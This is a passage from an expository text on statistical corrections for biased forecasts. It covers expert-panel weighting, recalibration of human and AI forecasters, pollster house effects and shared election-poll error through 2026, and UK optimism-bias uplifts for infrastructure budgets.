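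Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts are just luck by shuffling each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times. If only luck were involved, the real panel's average calibration should have ranked in the top 5% of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Even when experts differ in skill, though, a short test can measure the differences too poorly to set good weights, as happened with the regression weights in economic surveys. The result therefore doesn't support Cooke and colleagues' conclusion that equal weighting can't be as good as performance weighting.

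In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, eight experts received weight in at least one of the 560 ways of holding out three questions. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from 0 to 100% depending on which questions were held out. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports an objection from Bolger and Rowe, who calculated that detecting a calibration difference of 0.1 would take 1,546 judgments.

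The effective number of questions is often smaller still. If several questions ask about terrorist attacks in different regions, one worldwide surge can make an expert wrong on all of them. Calleo estimates that the 18 to 21 test questions in three studies carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, though the estimates vary greatly with how he models the dependence between questions.

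In his simulations with eight experts and 20 test questions, performance weights without a cut-off reduced errors on new questions by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights. With the usual optimised cut-off, which put nearly all the weight on one or two experts, errors ranged from 6% lower to 1% higher. This suggests that test questions can be worth using even when there are too few to identify the best expert.

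How the analyst combines the experts' answers may matter more than how the answers are weighted. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of their averaged distributions was close to 200, with or without performance weights. Across 570 such predictions, Cooke and colleagues' figures imply that averaging distributions with equal weights cut the typical error by about 32%, and that performance weights increased the reduction to 39%. They don't appear to have held out any questions for this comparison, so it may overstate the seven-point gain from performance weights.

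### Treating each expert's report as evidence

A Bayesian decision maker would treat an expert's forecast as a doctor treats a test result, by asking how often the expert says such things when the event happens and when it doesn't. Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, assumes that an expert's stated log-odds follow a normal distribution with mean m₁ before events that happen, mean m₀ before events that don't, and variance σ² in both cases. Let L₀ be the log-odds of the base rate, the frequency of such events before anyone consults the expert. The expert's lean is

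d = (m₁ + m₀)/2 − L₀

and the calibration coefficient is

κ = (m₁ − m₀)/σ²

If the expert states log-odds of L, Bayes' rule gives

corrected log-odds = L₀ + κ(L − L₀ − d)

Suppose the base rate is 50%, so that L₀ = 0, and the expert's log-odds average 2 before events that happen and 0 before those that don't. The lean is then 1. If the variance is 2, κ is 1, and a stated 80% becomes 60%. If the variance is 4, κ is 0.5 and the same 80% becomes 55%, because a high forecast is weaker evidence when the expert's forecasts are noisier.

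This is the recalibration line again, with b = κ and a = (1 − κ)L₀ − κd, so a depends on the base rate whenever the expert is over- or underconfident. For an expert with no lean and κ = 0.5, a stated 40% should become 45% if half of such events happen, but 21% if only a tenth do. A line fitted to one kind of question can therefore fail on another, even if the expert behaves the same way on both.

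Kahn also allows for correlation between experts' errors. If N equally good experts have errors with a correlation of ρ, each one's weight is κ/[1 + (N − 1)ρ]. Suppose two experts say 70% and 80%, with a base rate of 50% and κ = 0.9. If their errors are independent, the combined probability is 88%, higher than either forecast. If the correlation is 0.95, it is 74%, roughly the average. (Kahn prints 76%, using a weight that doesn't match his formula.) With a correlation of 0.5, any number of experts together provide less than twice as much evidence as one.

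Kahn designed the model for small samples. A decision maker with few past cases can supply some of the numbers by judgement. The weights require only the experts' relative accuracy, which is easier to judge than how informative each expert is in absolute terms.

The tests don't show how well this works for people with short records. Kahn simulated ten experts forecasting 500 events and trained the model on half of them, a long record by the standards of expert panels. The model did as well as logistic regression, and simple averaging did as well as both when the correlation reached 0.5. The other tests used medical measurements as the "experts" instead of people.

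### Learning a correction for a whole group

When individual forecasters have short records, similar forecasters can share a correction. Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2014), in *Probability Aggregation in Time-Series*, did this with 2,365 volunteers who forecast 166 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2013. Half of the volunteers answered 36 questions or fewer, and most gave a single forecast on each. The model sorted the forecasts into five groups by the volunteers' self-rated expertise on the question, from 1 to 5.

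It assumes that

stated log-odds = group factor × best available log-odds + noise

where the best available log-odds change from day to day as news arrives. A factor of 2 means that the group is overconfident, and the model halves its log-odds. A factor of 0.5 means that it is underconfident. The forecasts alone can't determine the factors, because doubling all of them and halving the underlying log-odds would predict the same forecasts. The model therefore estimates the groups' factors relative to one another, then uses resolved questions to set the overall scale.

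These factors multiply a forecast's log-odds, which are zero at 50%, so they leave a 50% forecast unchanged and can't correct a lean towards yes or no. The researchers also reversed some questions so that half of the events counted as having happened, which would have hidden such a lean in the test.

They fitted the model to nine tenths of the questions, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until every question had been used for testing. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A moving average of the forecasts scored 0.102, a version of the model without the group factors or the overall scale scored 0.089, and the full model scored 0.082. About two thirds of the improvement came from better tracking of opinion over time and one third from correcting confidence.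 The gain from correcting confidence is small compared with the differences between questions.

All five groups were underconfident, though the self-described experts were the least so. The individuals in them may not have been underconfident, because averaging can make a group's forecast too cautious, as in the inflation surveys.

### Bias, information and noise

Two forecasters with the same score can need different corrections. Suppose events of a certain kind happen half the time. One forecaster always says 60%, and another says 40% or 60% at random. Both have an expected Brier score of 0.26. Recalibration fixes only the first forecaster's error, while averaging many forecasts like the second's removes the noise. A third forecaster, who can separate these events into those with a 30% chance and those with a 70% chance, has more information and an expected score of 0.21.

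Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues built the BIN model in *Bias, Information, Noise* (2021) to measure these three components. It treats a forecast as a signal that may be too high or low on average (bias), varies with the outcome (information), and varies for irrelevant reasons (noise). The model estimates which component accounts for the difference in accuracy between two groups, such as trained and untrained forecasters, by fitting both groups together.

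They applied it to four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by American intelligence agencies. Knowledge at Wharton reports that noise was a much bigger factor than expected. According to Entropic Thoughts' *Forecasting Accuracy*, a blog summary of the paper, training reduced noise slightly and working in teams reduced it a lot. Teams also had better information on short-term questions and less bias on long-term ones.

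In a later paper, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. Prediction markets and Bayesian methods also reduced bias and extracted more information.

These results suggest that recalibration has limited value for forecasts from people like the tournament volunteers, who had little to gain from the events they forecast. Forecasts from a panel of lobbyists could easily have more bias and less noise than the volunteers' forecasts.

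### Recalibrating AI forecasters

AI systems can build a track record much faster than people because they can answer hundreds of resolved questions quickly. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested a system that searches the web before forecasting. The system answered 400 questions dated October and November 2025 from ForecastBench, a public benchmark. Some questions had several resolution dates, which gave 791 outcomes.

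Murphy tried Platt scaling, the machine-learning name for a fitted recalibration line, and a version with a separate offset for each source of questions. He scored forecasts on the Brier index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), where always saying 50% earns 50. In preliminary tests with the model Kimi K2.5, Platt scaling raised the index by 1.5 points when the model hadn't seen a crowd forecast and by 0.7 when it had. The version with offsets raised it by 1.8 and 1.0 points in the same two conditions. Starting from an index of 70, a gain of 1.8 would lower the Brier score from 0.090 to 0.080.

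With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, neither method produced a clear gain. Having Gemini keep a running summary of its evidence and current probability raised the index by 3 points, more than either method did. A large record makes a correction easy to estimate, but there may be little bias left to correct, and one model's correction may not suit another. Developers also replace models often, so a record on questions that take years to resolve will usually come from a model that few people still use.

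Old questions can't safely fill the gap because of look-ahead bias. Murphy chose questions from after the models' stated training cut-off dates and filtered the search results, but a check still found later information in 1.5% of the results the system kept.

Weighting AI models by their answers to test questions has also improved their combined accuracy. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, adapted Cooke's idea to seven models, weighting each by how much probability it gave to correct answers. On the harder of two sets of exam questions, the weighted panel was right 87.8% of the time, compared with 83.8% for an equally weighted panel. The best single model scored 88.0%, so the weights mainly kept weaker models from lowering the panel's accuracy. The questions tested knowledge, and a model that does better on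 them may not be better at forecasting.

### When test questions differ from the questions that matter

Every method in this section assumes that experts make the same kinds of errors on the test questions as on the questions of interest. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that their results might not apply to other questions if the differences between experts are specific to the test. Likewise, experts' accuracy on forecasts that resolve within months may be a poor guide to the accuracy of their beliefs about long-run risk.

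Choosing test questions close to the real ones helps, but they are then likely to share causes with each other. In Calleo's model, if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, even a very large set can't provide more information than about 15 independent questions.

Experts with a stake in the answer pose a harder problem. Suppose a chemical company's toxicologist answers ten test questions about other firms' products and one real question about the company's own. The toxicologist can answer the test questions carefully and honestly without hurting the employer, and doing so increases the weight given to the toxicologist's estimates. On the real question, a low estimate of the danger helps the employer, and years may pass before anyone can check it. The test answers would show no bias, so recalibration based on them would not correct a biased answer to the real question.

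Cooke's weights could increase the damage from a biased answer. In an equally weighted panel of ten, an expert who shades an answer by 10 units moves the panel's mean by 1. If the toxicologist receives 80% of the weight because of good test results, the same shading moves the mean by 8.

Scoring the real forecasts would discourage shading if the outcomes are known soon enough for experts to care. Satopää and colleagues' volunteers knew that the organisers would calculate their Brier scores and publish the best ones, which rewarded them for stating what they believed. If outcomes are years away, the analyst can instead look for test questions on which the expert has the same stake, such as the unpublished results of earlier safety trials of the company's products. An expert who recognises these as test questions still has reason to answer them honestly, so finding no bias in those answers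 would not rule out shading on the real question.

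## Correcting election polls for each pollster and for the error they share

Election polls can be checked against the result within weeks, so they don't need the test questions used to check an expert panel's forecasts. A campaign can produce hundreds of polls, but they are all checked against the same result, so each election adds only one measurement of how far polls miss as a group.

### Estimating each pollster's lean

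Pollsters differ in how they reach people, word questions and weight answers (counting some respondents more heavily so that the sample resembles the electorate). These choices tend to push a pollster's results in the same direction from one poll to the next. Researchers call this lean a house effect, where "house" means the polling company.

House effects can look like changes in opinion. If a pollster that leans 2 points towards a party publishes one week, and another that leans 2 points against it publishes the next, the party appears to lose 4 points although no voter has changed sides. Economic surveys have a similar problem when their respondents change between rounds.

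The political scientist Simon Jackman (2005), in *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign*, estimates house effects and changing opinion together. His model has two parts:

poll result = true support that day + house effect + sampling error

true support today = true support yesterday + a small random change

Larger polls count for more because they tend to have smaller sampling errors. The model attributes a rise across all pollsters to a change in opinion. If one pollster's results stay above the others' when they survey the same days, it attributes the gap to a house effect.

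A forecaster can measure these gaps during a campaign. With twenty same-day pairs of polls from two pollsters, and 1,000 respondents in each poll, the forecaster could estimate the difference between the pollsters' leans with a standard error of about half a point.

Jackman applied the model to the 2004 Australian election, using 66 polls from five organisations. The polls measured support for the governing Coalition after allocating minor parties' voters to one of the two main sides. Differences between the organisations accounted for 41% of the variation in the poll results. In the second half of 2004, the polls ranged from 42% to 54%, a wider range than the results of 22 elections since 1949.

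### What comparing pollsters cannot reveal

Suppose three pollsters report 52%, 50% and 48% for a party at the same time, with samples so large that sampling error hardly matters. Relative to their average, their offsets are +2, 0 and −2 points, and subtracting these gives 50% for all three. If the party's true support is 47%, the pollsters' actual biases were +5, +3 and +1 points, and the corrected figures are all still 3 points too high.

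Jackman's model can't detect a shared error either, because adding 3 points to true support on every day and subtracting 3 from every house effect would leave its predicted polls unchanged. *Evidence of Systematic Bias in 2008 Presidential Polling*, a 2008 preliminary report that compared American pollsters day by day, acknowledges that it could measure one agency's bias only relative to another's. Gaps between groups of AI forecasters likewise show only relative bias.

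The analyst therefore needs a constraint from outside the polls. During a campaign, analysts often set the average house effect to zero, which assumes that the pollsters are right on average. After the election, they can use the actual result instead. Jackman fixed the Coalition's election-day support at its actual 52.74%, and he writes that the model "unravels" without this constraint. The table compares his estimates with what the zero-average constraint would have implied.

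| Pollster | Bias measured against the result (points) | Lean if the average is set to zero (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Galaxy | +0.1 | +3.0 |
| ACNielsen | −1.1 | +1.8 |
| Newspoll | −2.9 | 0.0 |
| Roy Morgan | −4.9 | −2.0 |
| ANU/ninemsn | −5.7 | −2.8 |

With the zero-average constraint, Galaxy would have seemed to favour the Coalition by 3 points although it was almost exactly right, and Newspoll would have seemed unbiased although it understated the Coalition by nearly 3 points. The corrected polls would have put the Coalition at about 49.8% on election day. Jackman assumed a zero average in a version written before the vote, but concluded afterwards that the data did not support it.

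He proposed using the 2004 biases to correct polls at the next election. The estimates have 95% intervals of plus or minus 1.5 to 2 points, but these cover only the uncertainty about the biases in 2004. Data from one election can't show how much a pollster's bias changes between elections, however many polls are included.

### Why more polls do not remove shared error

Let each poll's error be the sum of an error common to all polls in the election and an independent error of its own. For N polls, the standard deviation of the average's error is

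√(shared² + individual²/N)

If the shared error has a spread of 2.5 points and the individual errors have a spread of 3, the error in the average of 25 polls has a spread of √(6.25 + 0.36), or about 2.6 points. Averaging 100 polls would reduce it only to about 2.5. A single poll's error has a spread of 3.9 points, so the average of 25 polls is only slightly more accurate than the average of two such polls with fully independent errors.

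Suppose a candidate averages 51.5% in those 25 polls. Someone who ignored the shared error would calculate a spread of 0.6 points and a 99% chance that the candidate is ahead. With the shared error included, the chance is about 72%.

The figure of 2.5 is realistic. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compares the Republican's share of the two-party vote in 4,221 polls with the election results. The polls come from the last three weeks of 608 American state-level races between 1998 and 2014. The paper's model splits the error into a bias common to all polls in a race and the variation of individual polls around it, which includes house effects. Because some races had few polls, the model shrinks each race's estimated bias towards the average.

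| Office | Root mean squared error (points) | Expected from random sampling alone | 95% intervals that contained the result | Average size of shared bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate | 3.7 | 2.0 | 73% | 2.1 |
| Governor | 3.9 | 2.1 | 74% | 2.3 |
| President | 2.5 | 2.0 | 88% | 1.2 |

To check the model, the researchers ran it on simulated polls with no shared bias, and it estimated a shared bias of only about 0.2 points. If shared biases follow a normal distribution, an average size of 2.1 points implies a standard deviation of about 2.6. Shared error would then account for roughly half of the squared error in Senate and governor polls, and just over a third in presidential polls.

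Pollsters share errors partly because they use similar methods to guess who will vote, so a surprise in turnout affects them all. They also struggle to reach the same groups of people. Biases are also correlated across races, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.50 between two contests in the same state and year, such as governor and senator.

Over the whole period, however, errors centred near zero for all three offices. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues considered this unsurprising, because pollsters have strong reasons to notice and correct a lasting lean. Shared bias was large in individual races but did not consistently favour either party, so a permanent offset would have achieved little.

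### Subtracting the last election's error

A shared bias can persist for a few elections. *House effects in New Zealand voting intention polls*, a 2017 post on the blog freerangestats.info, finds that all three pollsters it compares seem to have underestimated support for the New Zealand First party in both 2011 and 2014.

The error in American polls looked even more persistent after 2014. Washington Post figures quoted in Political Wire's *Are Midterm Polls Underestimating Republicans?* (2026) show that polls overstated Democrats by 3 points in 2016, 4.7 in 2020 and 2.9 in 2024. The errors in the 2018 and 2022 midterms were less than a point.

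These and later figures refer to the margin between the candidates, where errors are about twice as large as on vote share. For example, a poll showing 52 to 48 in a race that ends 50 to 50 is off by 2 points on each candidate's share and 4 on the margin.

There was also evidence of a lasting cause. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) used a survey of 60,000 people to estimate the correlation between supporting Donald Trump and taking part, at −0.0045 in 2016 and −0.0030 in 2024. Even a correlation that small can distort a poll badly, because the survey reaches only a tiny fraction of the population.

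In August 2026 the Republican pollster Patrick Ruffini published a chart showing that August polls of Senate races had overstated Democrats by about 6 points over the last four election cycles. In *Are the polls overestimating Democrats again?*, G. Elliott Morris (2026) warned against adjusting polls on that basis, noting that the four cycles included two with large errors and two in which polls did much better.

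Ruffini made a narrower claim in his October follow-up, according to Talking Points Memo's *Josh Goes Back to the Big Senate Data Dive* (2026). He said that in midterms the average bias had nearly disappeared by election day, but Republicans still tended to do better than their polls in Republican states, where most of the close Senate races were.

The opposite happened in November 2026. Morris (2026) reports in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* that Democrats beat their final polling averages by 3.5 points on average, and that they beat those averages in 18 of 22 Senate races. The polls missed by about 9 points in Texas, a Republican state. In the national House vote, polls had Democrats ahead by about 9 points, and they were on track to win by about 14.

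Keeter's *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (2026), an analysis for the Pew Research Center, also found that polls generally understated the Democrats' advantage. *Early 2026 election analysis finds polls understated Democratic margins* (2026) reports preliminary figures in which Democrats beat their polling averages by at least 2 points in 23 of 27 races for senator and governor.

The table shows the results of two simple corrections on this record. Positive errors mean polls overstated the Democrats. The figures up to 2024 are the Post's and those for 2026 are Morris's, and the two sets cover somewhat different races. The small errors of 2018 and 2022 are treated as zero.

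| Election | Error in the polls (points of margin) | After subtracting the previous election's error | After subtracting the error from four years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | +3.0 | | |
| 2018 | 0 | −3.0 | |
| 2020 | +4.7 | +4.7 | +1.7 |
| 2022 | 0 | −4.7 | 0 |
| 2024 | +2.9 | +2.9 | −1.8 |
| 2026 | −3.5 | −6.4 | −3.5 |

Subtracting the previous election's error would have raised mean squared error from 8.6 to 20.5 over the five elections from 2018 to 2026. Even if the 2018 and 2022 errors were a full point in the direction most favourable to this rule, the rule would still have raised it by about 70%. The rule never helps in the table, because it applies each presidential election's error to the next midterm and each midterm's error to the next presidential election.

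Subtracting the error from four years earlier looks much better, lowering mean squared error from 10.7 to 4.6 over the four elections from 2020 to 2026. But the whole gain comes from 2020 and 2024, when Trump was on the ballot as he had been in 2016, and this rule is easy to choose after seeing the results. The Constitution bars Trump from running in 2028, so the next presidential election will differ from those three.

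Averaging the error over more elections would also have failed in 2026. From 2016 to 2024 the mean error was about 2.1 points in the Democrats' favour, more than twice its standard error. Subtracting it from the 2026 polls would have increased the miss from 3.5 points to 5.6. Subtracting half of it would have increased the miss to about 4.6.

Isakov and Kuriwaki (2020), in *Towards Principled Unskewing*, applied the 2016 polling error to 2020 more carefully. They estimated Trump's support from the 2020 polls by assuming that his supporters were as reluctant to respond as in 2016, that weighting had not improved and that turnout was similar. This raised his share of the two-party vote by one point in the median battleground state, or about 2 points on the margin. The polls overstated Biden's margin in the states by about 4 points, so the correction was in the right direction but about half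 as large as needed.

Their adjustment also doubled the uncertainty around the estimated vote share. The wider uncertainty would have been useful in 2026 too, when the shift in Trump's favour would have made the polls less accurate.

### When pollsters correct themselves

Pollsters also study their past errors and change their methods, so a forecaster who ignores those changes can correct the same error twice. If polls overstate Democrats by 3 points and pollsters then fix the cause, a forecaster who still subtracts 3 points will understate Democrats by 3.

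John Lapinski, the director of elections at NBC News, told Penn Today that the weighting changes pollsters made after 2016 seemed to work in 2018. But in 2020 the polls had their largest error of the period. The 2018 midterm was a poor test of the changes, perhaps because Trump was not on the ballot.

Many pollsters now weight their samples by party or by how respondents say they voted in the last election. Nearly 70% of national polls did so in 2024, according to a Pew analysis cited in Neal Rothschild's *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* (2026). This can correct a shortage of Trump voters, but only if people report their past votes accurately.

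Before the 2026 election, Nuttycombe and Foley warned in *Total Recall Bias* that some of Trump's 2024 voters no longer said they had supported him. Suppose a perfectly representative sample of 100 voters contains 50 who backed Trump in 2024 and 50 who backed Kamala Harris, and now favours Democrats by 53 to 47. Two of the Trump voters have switched to the Democrats and say they didn't vote in 2024. The pollster therefore counts 48 Trump voters and 50 Harris voters, and gives the 48 more weight to make the groups equal. The poll then shows a Democratic lead of about 4 points instead of the correct 6.

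Nuttycombe and Foley estimated that this effect would make polls understate Democrats by 1 to 2 points in the national House vote. They got the direction right, but even 2 points is less than half of the polls' eventual miss of about 5 points.

Weighting polls to the last presidential result causes a further problem at midterms, because different people vote. In Virginia's 2025 election for governor, polls that asked about past votes had samples that, on average, matched the state's 2024 result. An exit poll suggested that the people who voted in 2025 had favoured Harris by about 6 points more than that result.

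Morris blames turnout for most of the 2026 miss. In his own September and October polls, people who said they would definitely vote favoured Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the actual result. His final published poll had Democrats ahead by only 12. He found that the pollsters who relied most on people's past voting to predict turnout had the largest errors.

His evidence comes mainly from his own poll, and he notes that he can't rule out that the poll had too few Trump voters who had switched to the Democrats. Pew considered it too early to identify the cause. The cause matters because each explanation implies a different correction. An error in recalled votes would recur as long as pollsters use the same weights and voters keep denying how they voted, whereas a turnout error could reverse when different people stay at home.

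Individual house effects can change for the same reasons. *Time-varying house effects in New Zealand political polls*, another 2017 post on freerangestats.info, lets one pollster's lean change from the date the pollster added an online sample. After that date, the model treats the pollster almost as a new source with a shorter record.

In six close 2026 Senate races, *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) reports average errors ranging from 2.1 points for the New York Times/Siena poll to 7.15 for Emerson. Emerson's figure can't be used as a new offset because it is an average of absolute errors, which ignores their direction. It also covers only four of the races, all in one election.

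For polls as a group, adding 2026 to the record lowers the average overstatement of Democrats since 2016 to about 1.2 points, with a standard error of the same size. Even if the true bias were 1.2 points, an offset would need more than six elections, or over twelve years, to break even, and pollsters would have to keep making the same errors throughout that time.

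## Correcting building budgets with the record of similar projects

A city planning its first metro line has no earlier metro forecasts of its own, so officials who want to correct its cost estimate have to use the record of similar projects elsewhere. British officials add a percentage, called an optimism bias uplift, based on how far the costs of comparable projects exceeded their estimates. Cost forecasts are usually too low, so their bias is negative and the correction raises them.

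The standard way to calculate an uplift is reference class forecasting. The idea goes back to a 1977 paper by psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that planners pay too little attention to how similar plans turned out. Promoters may also underestimate costs on purpose to win approval. Past overruns reflect both causes, so the uplift doesn't separate them.

### Reading an uplift off past overruns

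The analyst chooses a class of finished projects that resemble the planned one. For each project, the analyst divides the actual cost by the forecast cost, both in the same year's prices, and subtracts 1 to get the overrun. The funders then decide what chance of exceeding the corrected budget they will accept, and the analyst sets the uplift at the overrun that only that share of past projects exceeded.

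Suppose ten past projects had overruns of 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 50, 70 and 110%. The median is 25%, so an estimate of £200 million becomes £250 million if the funders accept an even chance of an overrun. If they accept only a one-in-five chance, they add 50%, which would have covered eight of the ten projects, and the budget becomes £300 million.

The average overrun is 35%, higher than the median because a few projects went badly wrong. *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research* (De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2021) recommends budgeting for the average overrun, since a large enough group of projects should then stay within its total budget. Correcting by the average also gives the smallest expected squared error. An uplift at the 80th percentile deliberately makes most forecasts too high, which suits a funder for whom an overrun would be much worse than tying up money unnecessarily.

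Estimating a high percentile takes a longer record than it may seem. If the new project's overrun is equally likely to take any rank among the eleven, the chance that it will be no larger than the eighth-smallest of the ten past overruns is 8/11, or 73%. The 50% uplift therefore leaves a 27% chance of exceeding the raised budget, rather than 20%. With 20 past projects, that chance would be 24%.

### Where the British uplifts come from

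In 2002 the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald reviewed 50 public projects from the previous two decades, each costing over £40 million. HM Treasury cited the review in its first guidance on optimism bias in 2003. A table in its *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* gives a range of uplifts for each type of project. The upper values are average past overruns at the outline business case, an intermediate planning stage. They are 24% for standard buildings, 44% for standard civil engineering, 66% for non-standard civil engineering and 200% for equipment and development.

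The Department for Transport wanted figures for its own kinds of project, which Flyvbjerg, Glenting and Rønnest (2004) supplied in *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning*. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) describes this as the first practical use of reference class forecasting and reports samples of 172 roads, 46 railways and 34 bridges and tunnels. According to *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), a railway budget needed an uplift of 40% to bring the chance of an overrun down to 50%, and 68% to bring it down to 10%.

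The consultancy Oxford Global Projects later expanded the database in *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020). The department adopted the new averages in 2021. In the table, the early, outline and final stages are the three business cases a project passes through before construction.

| Project type | Past projects | Uplift, early stage | Uplift, outline stage | Uplift, final stage | Median overrun, final stage | 80th percentile, final stage |
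|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads (UK only) | 202 | 46% | 23% | 20% | 18% | 37% |
| Rail | 355 | 56% | 33% | 30% | 19% | 60% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 117 | 55% | 32% | 28% | 20% | 62% |
| Buildings | 149 | 70% | 48% | 44% | 13% | 84% |
| IT | 5,303 | 69% | 50% | 42% | 0% | 50% |
| Rolling stock | 20 | 61% | 38% | 35% | 30% | 64% |

These records include enough projects to support an average uplift. If the gap between the median and the 80th percentile reflects the overall spread, rail overruns have a standard deviation of about 50 percentage points around an average of 30. The break-even rule then requires only three past projects, compared with 28 for one-year earnings forecasts. A few extreme overruns could make the true spread larger, but 355 projects would be enough even if it were much larger.

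Percentiles are less reliable. The median rail overrun was 40% in the sample of 46 projects and 19% in the sample of 355. Differences in how the two studies defined the estimate may explain part of the change. Even so, a planner who applied the old median uplift to a typical project in the new database would have overestimated its cost by about 18%.

The early-stage uplifts also rest on less evidence than the sample sizes suggest. For all six types in the table, the average overrun is 26 or 27 points higher at the early stage than at the final stage, and the 80th percentile is 61 points higher. Six separate records of early estimates would be unlikely to agree so closely. Oxford Global Projects presumably estimated one adjustment for the early stage and added it to every type.

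De Reyck and colleagues also objected to leaving the highest and lowest 5% of overruns out of the averages, because extreme results are part of the risk an uplift should cover.

### The rules in 2026

The UK government's *Green Book* (2026) requires public bodies to adjust their estimates of costs, benefits and completion times for optimism bias at the start of an appraisal. Each body should base the adjustment on its own average past errors or those of similar bodies. A body without this evidence can use the Treasury's generic values.

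HM Treasury promised to update those generic values in early 2021, in *The 2020 Green Book review and Refresh*, but its *Green Book supplementary guidance* (2013) lists no update since April 2013. The 200% uplift for equipment and development is therefore still available as a default. De Reyck and colleagues doubted that figure when the transport department was applying it to IT projects, and suggested that it may never have been accurate.

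The table's uplifts for transport projects come from the Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* (May 2024), which the department has since replaced. The changes it announced in *Forthcoming change* (2026), after the new Green Book appeared, concern discount rates, private finance and similar matters, not the cost uplifts.

### Whether corrected budgets were closer to actual costs

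Oxford Global Projects also reviewed tests of the method. The uplifts come from the firm's database, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its review includes some unfavourable results.

In the cleanest test, Bayram and Al-Jibouri calculated uplifts from three quarters of a set of 420 building projects in Turkey and applied them to the rest. This made the forecasts more accurate, though how much depended on the measure of error. Reference class forecasting did better than the other methods for estimates made before the design stage, but simple regression and a type of neural network did better for estimates made after it.

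Batselier and Vanhoucke found that reference class forecasts for 56 construction projects were more accurate than either simulations or projections from each project's progress so far. The best class was the narrowest, made up of projects by the same company. But a study of 65 projects at a chemical company concluded that the method suits only large, similar projects.

The studies above test forecasts after the fact, but Liu and Napier examined budgets that a client had used. They compared 11 Sydney Water projects budgeted using a method that draws on past projects to 30 budgeted conventionally. Final costs averaged 3.5% below budget for the 11 and 5.2% above for the 30, with standard deviations of 5.9 and 9.6 percentage points. The typical (root-mean-square) error was therefore about 7% with the new method and 11% without it.

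An uplift alone can't explain that result. Raising the 30 conventional budgets by 9% would have reduced their standard deviation only from 9.6 to about 8.8 points. The new method also estimated risks for each component separately, which may have helped. Or the 11 projects may have been easier to predict. The comparison starts when the contract was awarded, after many of the surprises in a project's early planning have already happened.

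A larger budget also makes an overrun less likely, even if the amount was badly chosen. Two studies of British offshore wind farms, one covering nine projects and the other ten, recommended larger budgets because projects would be more likely to stay within them, but this doesn't show that the larger budgets would be more accurate.

The most useful test would compare the uplifted forecasts made in Britain since 2004 to the projects' actual costs. De Reyck and colleagues asked for this analysis. They also wanted the uplifts tested on projects that were not used to calculate them, but could not do this themselves because the data were confidential.

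### Which projects count as similar

*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) calls the choice of reference class "both art and science", and it can matter more than anything else in the calculation. British IT projects overran by 9% on average at the final stage, while the worldwide class overran by 42%. The transport department uses 42%, which raises a £10 million estimate to £14.2 million instead of £10.9 million. Oxford Global Projects advised using international data when there are fewer than 20 British projects, but the British IT class has 171.

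For bridges and tunnels, the difference is reversed. The six British projects overran by an average of 60%, compared with 28% for the full class of 117. The difference in overruns was not statistically significant, but a test with only six British projects would have missed all but a very large difference.

Shrinkage uses a weighted average of the two classes instead of choosing one. If individual overruns have a standard deviation of 50 points and true national averages vary around the world average by 15, the six British bridges and tunnels get 35% of the weight, and the uplift is about 39%. IT overruns may vary more, but even with a standard deviation of 100 points, the 171 British projects would get 79% of the weight, and the uplift would be about 16%. The 15 points are a guess, but only a much smaller figure would justify an uplift near 42%.

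A promoter who can choose the class will be tempted to choose one with small overruns. The department limits this by fixing the main categories in advance and making the final decision on the uplift itself.

Some of the data are also old. The rail record runs from 1964 to 2011, and the buildings record begins in 1851. If estimators have improved since the older projects, perhaps because officials began to check for optimism, an uplift based on the whole record will be too large.

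### Correcting the same error twice

Estimators often allow for risks before anyone applies an uplift. In an example from the department's guidance, a local road has a base cost of £24.6 million. A risk assessment, which lists what could go wrong and multiplies the cost of each risk by its probability, adds £4.5 million, for a total of £29.1 million. Applying the 23% uplift to the base cost instead gives £30.25 million. Applying it to the £29.1 million would give £35.8 million and count many of the same risks twice.

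Analysts should measure past overruns from the same kind of estimate that will receive the uplift. Before 2021 the department applied its uplifts to risk-adjusted costs, and the final-stage uplift was 3% for roads and 4% for rail. The current figures of 20% and 30% apply to the base cost, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. De Reyck and colleagues consider either approach sound if the analyst applies it consistently. Promoters now report a total that includes either the uplift or the known risks. They usually choose the uplift because a list of known risks leaves out the unforeseen ones.

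Hidden margins are harder to remove. An engineer may assume high concrete prices instead of declaring a contingency. If engineers on past projects did the same, their margins have already reduced the recorded overruns, and the uplift is still right. The uplift will be too large if hidden margins have grown since then, and too small if promoters lower their base estimates because they expect it.

### Projects that never finished and budgets that get spent

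The record contains only completed projects. A promoter may cancel a project because its expected cost has doubled, and a project that is years late may not have a final cost yet. Leaving out these projects makes the uplift too small.

Suppose the class of ten also included two projects that their promoters cancelled after the expected cost had more than doubled. The 50% uplift would then cover eight projects in 12 instead of eight in ten, and the median overrun would rise from 25% to 35%. Percentiles such as the median are easier to calculate here than the average, because the analyst needs to know only that the two overruns would have been large, not how large.

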